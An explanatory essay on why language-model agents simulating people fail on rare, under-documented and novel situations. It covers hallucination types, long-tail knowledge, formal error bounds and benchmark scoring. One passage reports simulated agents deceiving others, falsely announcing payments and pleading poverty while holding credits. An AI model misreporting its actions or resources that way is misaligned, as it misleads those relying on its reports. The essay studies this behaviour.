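# Why language-model agents fail on rare, specialised and new social situations

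## Language models as simulated people: the terms and the setting

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it and repeats the process. Since about 2023, researchers have used these models to stand in for people. The models answer surveys as a certain sort of person would, play the neighbours in a simulated town, or serve as a simulated population for testing a policy. They handle ordinary life rather well, but are much less dependable on obscure facts, on people who left little writing behind, and on rules that nobody has lived under yet. Explaining this difference requires terms from machine learning and from social simulation, an older field that has only recently started using language models.

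### How a model comes to play a person

Developers build a model in two stages. During pre-training, the program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to get better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, such as web pages, encyclopaedias and computer code. Nobody marks which statements in that text are true. The weights end up holding a lopsided statistical record of how people write. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review of language models in social simulation, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) point out that Western and English-speaking cultures take up far more of the text than others do.

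In post-training, the next stage, developers tune the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses, often adding human ratings, until it follows requests and answers helpfully and safely. A model that has only been pre-trained may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, because lists of questions are common on the web.

A prompt is the text that a user or a program gives the finished model for one task, and a persona is the part of a prompt that describes a person for the model to act out. A persona can be as short as "a 55-year-old rural factory worker" or run to several pages of life history. Taillandier and colleagues note that most simulations leave the weights unchanged and rely entirely on prompts. In these simulations, whatever a simulated person "knows" was either fixed in the weights before the simulation began or added to the prompt by software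 while it was running.

### A rule that fits on one line

Social scientists simulated people long before language-model agents existed. An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individual agents act and interact, so that a researcher can watch patterns form in the group. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, explain the idea with a flock of starlings, which turns together without a leader because each bird responds to its neighbours. Emergence is the formation of a group-level pattern from local interactions like these, without central direction. In social science, the method goes back to Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation in the early 1970s.

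A good specimen is the rule that grew out of Frank Bass's 1969 model of how new products spread, which he applied to colour television among other things. It has two parameters. The number p stands for outside influence such as advertising, and q for the influence of people who have already adopted. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, give the agent-based version. At every step, which often represents a year, the computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1 for each agent who has not yet adopted, and the agent adopts if

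*first draw < p*, or *second draw < q × (neighbours who have adopted ÷ all neighbours)*.

Their baseline values are p = 0.01 and q = 0.15. For an agent with ten neighbours, four of whom have adopted, the advertising draw succeeds with probability 0.01 and the neighbour draw with probability 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06. Both draws fail with probability 0.99 × 0.94 = 0.9306, so the agent has about a 7% chance of adopting this year. That chance would be 1% if none of its neighbours had adopted and about 16% if all ten had. Across a whole network, adoption is slow at first, speeds up as more agents have adopting neighbours, and levels off once few non-adopters remain.

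The rule is crude, but its simplifications are easy to see. A modeller who thinks q is too high can lower it and run the simulation another thousand times on an ordinary computer. The agents also do only what the rule allows, so a Bass agent will never claim to own a television it doesn't have. But real people remember, tell stories and argue. Larooij and Törnberg describe decades of complaints that agents following if-then rules do none of this, and that the rules often reflect little more than the modeller's hunch. Language models seemed to offer a way to address these complaints.

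### What changes when a language model decides

Zeng and colleagues, who think language agents are too detailed to make useful models, work through the swap as a thought experiment. They imagine a hundred agents with personas, including Novy, an enthusiast for new technology, and Stony, a cautious traditionalist. After the agents talk, the language model generates each one's decision on whether to adopt, which replaces the parameters p and q. Stony still has some probability of adopting this year, but nobody specified it, and the only way to find it is to run the same prompt many times and count how often Stony adopts.

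A conversation takes minutes but a Bass step covers a year, so one chat has to represent twelve months of changing opinion. The model also keeps nothing from one prompt to the next, so unless software includes last year's conversation in this year's prompt, Stony responds as if meeting the product for the first time.

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known answer to the memory problem, a cartoon town of 25 agents called Smallville. The agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old, but larger systems still borrow much of Smallville's design.

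Each agent begins as a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, is described as a man who runs the pharmacy, loves his family and knows the old couple next door. The software splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each piece as a memory in a list called the memory stream. It then adds whatever the agent does or perceives to this list as a dated English sentence.

The stream soon outgrows what the model can take in at once, so a retrieval step scores every memory before a decision and passes on only the best. The score is the sum of three quantities, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

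- Recency shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory. After a day untouched, a memory stands at about 0.89 before rescaling.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model itself assigns when the memory is stored. Cleaning the room got a 2, asking a crush on a date an 8.
- Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning lies to the present situation, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts.

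Reflection turns raw observations into general conclusions. Whenever the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day, the software gives the model the hundred latest records and prompts it for three high-level questions that could be answered from them. The software then retrieves memories for each question, prompts the model for conclusions and the records that support them, and adds the conclusions to the stream, where later reflections can build on them. When an agent called Klaus is asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, he names the dormitory neighbour he passes most often if he lacks reflection, but with reflection he names Maria, who shares his interest in research.

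Planning addresses a problem with next-word prediction, which can produce actions that are plausible one at a time but absurd as a full day. If the model is prompted at noon for what Klaus is doing, it has him eat lunch, and it does the same at 12:30 and one o'clock because lunch is likely at each of those times. The software therefore first prompts the model for a plan of the day in five to eight broad pieces, then splits these into hours and the hours into stretches of five to fifteen minutes. At each time step, it also checks whether something the agent has just seen calls for a change of plan.

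Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party and let the town run for two game days. Twelve other agents heard about the party, and five of them came. A hundred human evaluators ranked the agents' interview answers as more believable than those of stripped-down versions and those that crowdworkers had written in the same roles. The study did not compare the agents with a real village, and there are signs that such a comparison would have shown them to be unrealistic. They were overly polite and agreeable, which Park and colleagues attributed to instruction tuning, a part of post-training. Isabella rarely refused a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading or a networking event, and by the end she said she was interested in literature.

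Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) scaled up this design in *AgentSociety*, simulating over 10,000 agents with about 500 interactions each per day. Every agent has a fixed profile (age, education, personality) and a changing status that covers emotions, finances and relationships. Smallville left motivation to the language model, whereas AgentSociety uses explicit theories such as Maslow's hierarchy of needs. The software around the agents models urban space, an economy and a social network. Other projects are larger still, up to *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025). Model calls are expensive, and Taillandier and colleagues list the usual ways to cut the expense, which are to call the model less often or to hand routine choices to something smaller and cheaper. A larger simulation may therefore use the language model less for each agent.

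### One word for three failures

People who write about these systems use "hallucination" for at least three kinds of error. The simplest way to tell them apart is by what a reader would have to look up to catch each one.

A factual hallucination is a plausible but false statement about the world that the model presents as true. This is the ordinary sense of "hallucination", and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it, defining hallucination as "plausible yet nonfactual content". Such statements can be checked against an encyclopaedia or an archive. They have at least two sources, which *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls confabulation and semantic illusion. In confabulation, the model gets the answer wrong however the question is worded, presumably because the knowledge is absent or out of reach. In semantic illusion, the model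 gets one wording wrong but answers an equivalent one correctly.

A fabrication inside a simulation is an agent's claim about its simulated world that the simulation's record contradicts, so detecting one requires the simulation's log rather than general knowledge. In a simulation by Park and colleagues, an agent named Isabella knew that her neighbour Sam was running for mayor, but she added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. When the researchers asked the agents whom they knew and checked 453 answers against the agents' memory streams, they found six fabrications, or 1.3%. *Agent-Diff* (2026), which tests software agents, distinguishes three kinds of false claim: reporting an action that never took place, reporting success for an action that failed, and describing a state of affairs that does not exist. Other papers use broader definitions.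 *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) counts any action unfaithful to the agent's context, such as clicking a button that is not there. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) includes erroneous operations in reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication, which covers most of the mistakes an agent can make.

Behavioural infidelity is a mismatch between the actions simulated people choose and those real people choose in the same situation. Detecting it requires data on real people, and often requires comparing many choices at once. *OASIS* (2024), which simulated social media with up to a million agents, found that the agents were more susceptible than humans to the herd effect, the tendency to go along with the crowd. Any single agent that did so might look natural, so the mismatch was visible only in how many did. Distributional match, meaning agreement between the full distributions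 of simulated and human responses, is a better test than a correct average, because two sets of responses can have the same average and still be distributed differently.

An agent can commit one of these failures without committing the others. For example, a Smallville agent named Yuriko said that her neighbour, Adam Smith, had written *Wealth of Nations*. The model had correctly learned that the eighteenth-century economist of that name wrote the book, which led it to fabricate a claim about the neighbour.

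### Testing the distinctions on hard cases

When a language model simulates a person, a false statement can be the right output. Suppose a researcher simulates a man who believes that antibiotics cure colds, and the agent says they do. Many real people believe this, so an agent that gave the correct medical answer would be a worse simulation of him. The researcher can check the simulation against how often such men hold the belief. If four in ten real men do but all hundred simulated men profess it, the simulated population is unrepresentative even though each member is believable. The model might also be wrong about the medicine itself and have portrayed the man correctly by luck. Giving the same model a pharmacist's persona would reveal this, because it would then make an error that a real pharmacist would not.

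In Zeng and colleagues' thought experiment about a false shared memory, Novy tells Stony that the new product worked wonderfully and that Stony saw it too, then asks if he remembers. Stony saw no such thing, but he adopts the product. Novy's remark is a fabrication, and so is Stony's answer if he says he remembers. Stony's decision to adopt is harder to classify. Zeng and colleagues take it as a sign that the persona is fragile, because a man written as cautious should not be persuaded by one anecdote. But people sometimes accept memories that others suggest, so whether his decision is unfaithful depends on how often cautious people are persuaded this way, and the thought experiment has no data on that.

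The case also shows that "the record" needs some care. In a Smallville-style design the conversation itself enters Stony's memory stream. A later reflection could condense it into "Stony has seen the product work", and from then on his own memory would support the falsehood. Park and colleagues foresaw a deliberate version of this, which they call memory hacking. So an auditor has to compare an agent's claims with the log of events that the simulation engine keeps, because the agent's memories may already contain the error. (What happens when such errors pass from agent to agent is a further problem.)

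Payments are the clearest test of whether an agent did what it says it did, because a ledger leaves little to interpret. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for fifteen days. Agents started with three "compute credits" (CC), needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if their energy reached zero. In the town that mixed models from several companies, an agent called Genome announced "1 CC sent" two seconds after its transfer had failed for insufficient balance. The software blocks any payment that the balance does not cover, so Genome could only claim to have paid.

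Under the definitions above, this is a fabrication inside a simulation, and in the vocabulary of *Agent-Diff* it would be a false claim of success. Akkil and colleagues score it as deception. Taillandier and colleagues, citing the same project, write of fabricated claims about resources and recommend ledger checks to keep "ungrounded hallucinations" out of the simulation's state. The ledger shows that the claim was false, but not which description is right, because it doesn't record whether the model had registered the failed payment when it produced the sentence. A pattern of behaviour sometimes gives much more evidence than Genome's single line does. Another agent, Mira, held about 15 credits while broadcasting over several messages that it was dying and needed one credit, and it never recharged. Akkil and colleagues take this to rule out an out-of-date balance in the prompt.

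The most common false claim was the kind Mira made, pleading poverty while holding credits. The audit confirmed 32 instances across four of the towns, counting one plea sent to five neighbours as five. It also showed that fabrication is difficult to measure automatically. A language model had screened all 70,489 logged actions and flagged 81 as deceptive, but 14 of these were false alarms, some of them accurate reports of real thefts. Another 17 were boasts, such as having rewritten the ledger, that no record could confirm or refute, so fabrication can be measured only where the simulation records the relevant facts.

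None of this counts as behavioural infidelity, because these agents are not meant to match any human population. The *Emergence World* prompt describes each one as "an advanced AI agent". People also beg when they have money, and the experiment did not test whether Mira did so more often than people would.

### Three gaps in the record

The discussion so far has described how an output goes wrong. A separate question is why the model lacked what it needed. The answer "it was not in the training data" can mean any of three situations that have little in common.

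The long tail is the very large number of facts, people and situations that each appear only occasionally in the written record. The facts about a small museum or the working routine of an unusual trade, for example, may appear in a handful of documents among billions. The right answer exists in writing and the model may have processed it, so an explanation of the failure has to cover how many times a model must encounter a fact to retain it, and why it answers anyway when it hasn't retained the fact. More text on the subject should help, and so should putting the relevant document in the prompt.

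Text about how families quarrel over money or decide whom to trust is plentiful, but much of it comes from the urban, educated, English-speaking world. A model asked to play a villager from a region that has published little will still answer fluently, but it substitutes the answer of people from elsewhere. Taillandier and colleagues found that local patterns of decision give way to the model's dominant norms, while well-documented groups keep more of their variety. Park and colleagues had already warned that agents might portray marginalised groups badly because of a lack of data. Adding more text of the usual kind would not correct this substitution and might entrench it.

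Some social situations have not happened yet, such as the public's response to a tax that no government has levied, so no archive records them. Such a case is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs in kind from what the model trained on, and no data can be collected beforehand to fill the gap. The model has to infer a response from the incentives and from past cases that seem similar, so any explanation of its failures has to cover inference and its limits. These simulations are also the hardest to check, because there are no human data to compare them with. Piao and colleagues could compare their simulated hurricane with a real outcome because the hurricane had already struck, but Larooij and Törnberg raise the opposite worry about past events, that a model may simply reproduce what it has read about them.

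The Bass rule has the same gap, because nobody knows q for a product that has not gone on sale. But the modeller has to choose a value for q, and can then try 0.10 and 0.20 to see how much the result changes. When a language model decides for Stony, the equivalent guess is somewhere in the model's weights, so the modeller may not notice that it is a guess.

Events in Smallville are a fourth case, since no training text mentions Isabella's party. This is harmless as long as retrieval puts the right sentence in the prompt. Agents make mistakes when that sentence is missing, or when the model learned a more common pattern in training. For example, one dormitory bathroom in Smallville was for one person, but some agents walked in while it was occupied because dormitory bathrooms usually take several people at once. Park and colleagues thought that renaming it a "one-person bathroom" would probably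 fix the problem.

A single research question can involve all three gaps. For example, a study might ask how herders in a thinly documented region would respond to a kind of grazing quota that has never been tried. A model may get the local grasses wrong because few documents describe them, give the herders the attitudes of Texas ranchers, and have to guess how anyone would act under the quota. Giving the model a botanical survey would correct its errors about the grasses but not about the herders' attitudes. Interviews with the herders could correct those, but there would still be no evidence of how people behave under such a quota.

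## Why models invent facts about rare and specialised subjects

Whether a model is right about the herders' local grasses depends partly on how many training documents mention those grasses. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured this dependence for quiz questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence, using software that recognises names and links them to database entries. The count is rough, because when they read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant to it.

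BLOOM-176B, a large open model from 2022, answered 25% of questions correctly when its training data contained about ten relevant documents and over 55% when it contained about ten thousand. People who could read the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on the sampled questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so at least part of the relationship is causal.

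*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), traces the effect to training. Each sentence shifts the model's weights slightly towards predicting it, so the expected shift from a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears. Shifts from more common text can overwrite what the model learned from a rare fact. A generic continuation is also often more likely to be right. In the survey's example, a model may predict that someone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant, whoever that person was.

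This explains why a model lacks a rare fact, but not why it states a false one instead of outputting "I don't know".

### Why true training text still produces false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pre-training pushes models towards making false statements even if every sentence in the training data is true. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI at the time. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

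Their argument links generating statements to an easier-looking task, which is to label a given statement as valid or not. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns every statement a probability. If there are |E| plausible errors, the rule is to label a statement "valid" when its probability is above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

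*generation error ≥ 2 × test error − |V|/|E| − δ*,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. More exactly, δ is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of true text that does.

The proof considers the two ways a model can fail the test. If the model gives a false statement too much probability, it will generate that statement too often. If it gives true statements too little probability, a good deal of true text falls below the threshold. A well-calibrated model must generate below-threshold statements as often as they occur in true text, and most of the ones it generates will be false because there are many more false statements than true ones.

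Suppose a model has to name the birthday of Osk Brandling, an invented man whose birthday appears nowhere in its training data. It can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the model labels them all invalid, including the right one. Half the statements in the test are true, so its test error is 1/2. The formula then gives a generation error of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model actually names a wrong date 364 times out of 365. If the training data repeated Brandling's birthday often enough for the model to learn it, the test error would be zero and the formula would no longer imply any errors.

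Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has processed enough English can reject "Greatings" without having seen that mistake before. But it can't work out Brandling's birthday from a thousand other people's, because birthdays follow no such pattern. Kalai and colleagues' argument applies most strongly to facts like this, which they call arbitrary.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text badly and its δ would be large. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Similarly, a weather forecaster whose forecasts average 20% in a town where it rains on 40% of days could improve just by raising them all. So if people who write about birthdays usually give a date, a well-calibrated model will usually give one too.

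### The singleton rate

Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate to estimate how many of these errors to expect. This rate is the number of questions whose answers appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who estimated the probability that the next observation will be something new (the "missing mass") as the fraction of observations so far that had occurred only once.

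Suppose a corpus consists of ten sentences, each giving the birthday of an invented person. Five are about Mara Tellwright, a singer, and three are about Josip Arden, a mayor. Una Feld, a locksmith, and Tam Corrie, a beekeeper, have one each, from their obituaries. Two singletons in ten sentences make a singleton rate of 20%, so by Turing's estimate the next such sentence has about a 20% chance of being about someone new. The model can only guess the birthday of a person missing from the corpus. It could memorise Feld's birthday from her obituary, and her single mention matters because it suggests that the corpus missed many others like her.

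The theorem for arbitrary facts turns this into a lower bound. With a probability of at least 99%,

*error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ*,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Ten sentences are far too few for this to be informative, because the term with the square root is about 15. With 100 million sentences and the same singleton rate, that term shrinks to about 0.015 and 2/|E| is about 0.005, so a calibrated model must get at least 18% wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated algorithm comes close to this minimum. In the example, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%.

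The theorem depends on some strong assumptions:

- All the training statements are true, and "I don't know" counts as a valid answer.
- Each question has one correct answer, which is equally likely to be any of the candidates and is independent of the answers to other questions.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- Questions put to the model follow the same distribution as those in the training data.

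Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where some of these assumptions fail, for example because real training data contain falsehoods. But real facts are often less arbitrary than birthdays. A surname gives some clue to a birthplace, and a model that learns such clues could make fewer errors than the bound.

The singleton rate does not explain why language models have often invented references, a well-known kind of hallucination. Authors, journals and libraries all mention a published paper, so few references should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This is compatible with the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate.

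### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that it hasn't fully done so because most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

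Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and didn't answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

Their proposal is to choose a confidence threshold t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error, and state this in the prompt. An answer with probability q of being right then has an expected score of

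*q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)*,

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. Abstaining scores zero, so it wins wherever the expected score is negative:

| Chance of being right | t = 0, no deduction | t = 0.5, lose 1 | t = 0.75, lose 3 | t = 0.9, lose 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

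(The 2025 preprint misprints the deduction for t = 0.75 as 2.) If one point had been deducted for each error in the SimpleQA results above, GPT-5-mini would have scored −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2, both lower than a model that abstained on every question.

When told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. So it had been abstaining on some questions it would have answered correctly, and an instruction alone changed how often it abstained.

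Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy on four stronger models. The model generates two answers, compares them, and abstains if they disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer lost one point. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the remedy. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the remedy helped all four models at every level of deduction. Without the remedy, all four had negative scores at deductions of 3 and 9 points, so they still answered too often even when the prompt stated the penalty.

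The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it's unclear how much of today's guessing comes from the way developers score their models, because nobody in these experiments trained the same model under two grading rules.

### Familiar reasoning about obscure people

A model can fail on an obscure subject because it lacks the facts or because it reasons badly from them. Toroghi, Guo and Sanner (2025), in *CoLoTa*, tried to separate these causes. They took true-or-false questions and claims, mostly about well-known people and places, and rewrote them to be about obscure ones. For example, a question about François Mitterrand and Barack Obama meeting while both were presidents became one about whether Liau Hiok-hian and Virginia Raggi could have met while both were council members. Both versions need the same common-sense step of checking whether two terms of office overlap. The dataset has 3,300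 items, and Wikidata, a public database, contains the facts needed for all of them.

OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the five models in the study, fell from 88% accuracy on the original questions to 67% on the obscure ones, but still answered 97% of the obscure ones. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 84% accuracy on the original claims to 42% on the obscure ones. It declined to answer 29% of the obscure claims, so it was right on about 59% of those it answered, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

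Toroghi and colleagues then checked the reasoning behind o1's answers. Wikidata supported 95% of the facts that o1 stated on the original questions and 69% on the obscure ones. Every step followed logically from the previous steps in 100% of o1's answers to the original questions and 83% of its answers to the obscure ones. An answer can pass this second check even if it states a false fact, so the unfamiliar names seem to have damaged o1's logic too.

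This evidence has limits. GPT-3.5 Turbo's reasoning score fell only from 90% to 89%. Some of the rewritten questions are also harder in another way, because replacing a city with a person born in one adds a step. The models date from 2024 or earlier. A cleaner experiment would put the Wikidata facts in the prompt and measure how much of the gap remained.

### Error rates by subject in 2026

The company Artificial Analysis runs a recall test that deducts one point for each error, as in the t = 0.5 case above. The test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), covers 42 topics in six domains, including law and health, and scores range from −100 to 100. When it launched in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that the most accurate models did not score highest, because they tended to guess. The best score had reached 33 in the April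 2026 ranking update. It is 54 in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), even though this version drops questions that had become too easy.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a score of 46, which implies that it gets about 22% of all questions wrong. It therefore guesses on roughly two thirds of the questions it can't answer correctly, a proportion that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has the top score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it gets about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong, and mostly abstains on the rest. If 3 points were deducted for each error, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

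A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest rate, 4%, but it isn't among the top three scores, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%.

For error rates by subject, with and without search, the most detailed figures come from Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*. They put questions to each model in conversations of three turns and required a citation for every factual claim. For law, research and medicine, another model then looked up the cited sources and checked whether each one existed and supported the claim. For coding, it checked whole responses for invented software packages and functions. The newest models in the study are from late 2025. The figures are percentages of claims,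 or of responses in the case of coding, that contained a hallucination:

| Model | Law | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

These rates are very high partly because the standard is strict. A claim fails if the cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. The automatic judge agreed with human annotators on only 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The rates for law may be lower because some of the questions came from bar exams, which test widely taught rules.

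In law, citation error rates differ sharply by type of source. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the citations of three older models and found errors in 66.9% of those to precedents but only 14.8% of those to statutes. This fits the frequency argument if textbooks and websites repeat a statute more often than a typical court decision. Hallucinations also persist in legal practice. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites examples in filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026.

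Academic references follow a similar pattern. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that models invented 26.6% of references in AI and language research, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. AI researchers post most of their work freely online, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. The results are consistent with models inventing more references in fields that their training data covers less, but the study inferred each field's coverage, whereas Kandpal and colleagues counted documents.

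### What scale and search can fix

Larger models make fewer of these errors. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, the average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for the full GPT-5, and to 58.8% for its successor, GPT-5.2. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend in the BLOOM models and estimated that reaching good accuracy on rare facts through scale alone would take about a quadrillion parameters (weights), thousands of times more than BLOOM-176B had. That estimate assumed that later models would learn no more efficiently than BLOOM, and it now looks too pessimistic. But people keep producing new facts that only one document records, so there will always be some rare facts that a model hasn't learned.

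Collecting more text of the usual kind may help less than expected. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training datasets and found that they covered much the same facts, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

Search is a more direct remedy because the model no longer has to store the fact. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that, on Google's FACTS benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The memory and search scores come from separate tests, so the differences are only a rough guide to how much search helps.

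Fan and colleagues found that search doesn't always stop models from inventing facts. On research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a wrong reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose source didn't support them from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, the share of unsupported claims fell less, from 73.8% to 51.6%. One reason unsupported claims remained is that many papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so a model could find the right paper and still invent its contents. In law, search didn't help GPT-5.2-thinking.

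Software also has to find the right record for a question. Toroghi and colleagues tested two systems that combine a language model with Wikidata, and the better one got only 13% of the obscure questions right, even though Wikidata contained all the necessary facts. When a search finds nothing, selecting models for accuracy still favours those that guess, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Retrieval works when the document exists, the software finds it and the model uses it, which covers many missing facts but not all.

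### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim, made by others, that language models will always hallucinate. Their counterexample is a program that answers what it can from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", so it never hallucinates. The theorems above do not rule out this program, because they only imply that a model without errors must be poorly calibrated as a predictor of text. Pre-training works against such a model because it rewards calibration, but post-training can move a model away from calibration.

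The database program avoids errors by answering very few questions. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Such a model can therefore avoid hallucination only by leaving out some valid outputs, and the disagreement is about how much it must leave out in practice.

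Small open models can hallucinate often when asked about concepts that do not exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six such models. Gemma 3 hallucinated in 73.3% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in only 7.3%, but the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. On average, the models hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept existed and 33.4% when asked what it meant, which presupposes that it exists.

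Models may handle partly familiar subjects worse than invented ones. Fan and colleagues compared made-up artworks and papers with real but little-known ones, such as works in local galleries, and found that models abstained more often on the made-up items. They attribute this to rare subjects leaving some trace in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile but too little to make it reliable. If they are right, a model is most likely to invent facts about rare subjects such as small museums and unusual trades. GPT-5.2 abstained more on such questions when it reasoned before answering, so it can at least partly detect where its knowledge is unreliable.

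Abstention also suits an assistant better than a simulated person. An assistant can decline to give the beekeeper's birthday. But if a simulation requires a yes or no answer on whether Stony adopts the product this year, the model cannot abstain, and its guess is recorded in the results like any other decision.

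## Why models reproduce ordinary behaviour well

Language models often predict correctly how ordinary people will respond, even to things that no training document mentions. The best-known evidence began as a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. In a simple experiment of this kind, half the participants read a message, the other half don't, and everyone then answers the same question. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers.

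Hewitt and colleagues described a participant to GPT-4, added the text that the participant would read, and had the model generate an answer. They repeated this with many different participants to get a simulated average for each group, and used these averages to predict the effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated with the real results at r = 0.85 (1 would be a perfect linear correlation), and human forecasters did no better.

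Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) published the final version in *Nature*, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 might have reproduced results from its training data, so they separately analysed studies that were not yet public when that data ended, and the correlations remained high. The correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, but pooled expert forecasts there were only about as accurate as GPT-4's.

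The model also overestimated the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, a Queensland University of Technology researcher who wrote a commentary on the study. Correlation doesn't measure this error. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is still 1. A campaign using those predictions would choose the right message but could be badly misled about whether any of them was worth the money.

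Other tests support this. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, compared forecasts with the results of one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, and those of 119 experts at 0.87. GPT-3.5's correlated at only 0.07, so fluency alone does not give a model this ability. Field experiments are harder to predict because they record what people do, not only what they say in surveys. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reported 78% accuracy on 276 of them, with lower accuracy on those about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

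### Many descriptions of the same habits

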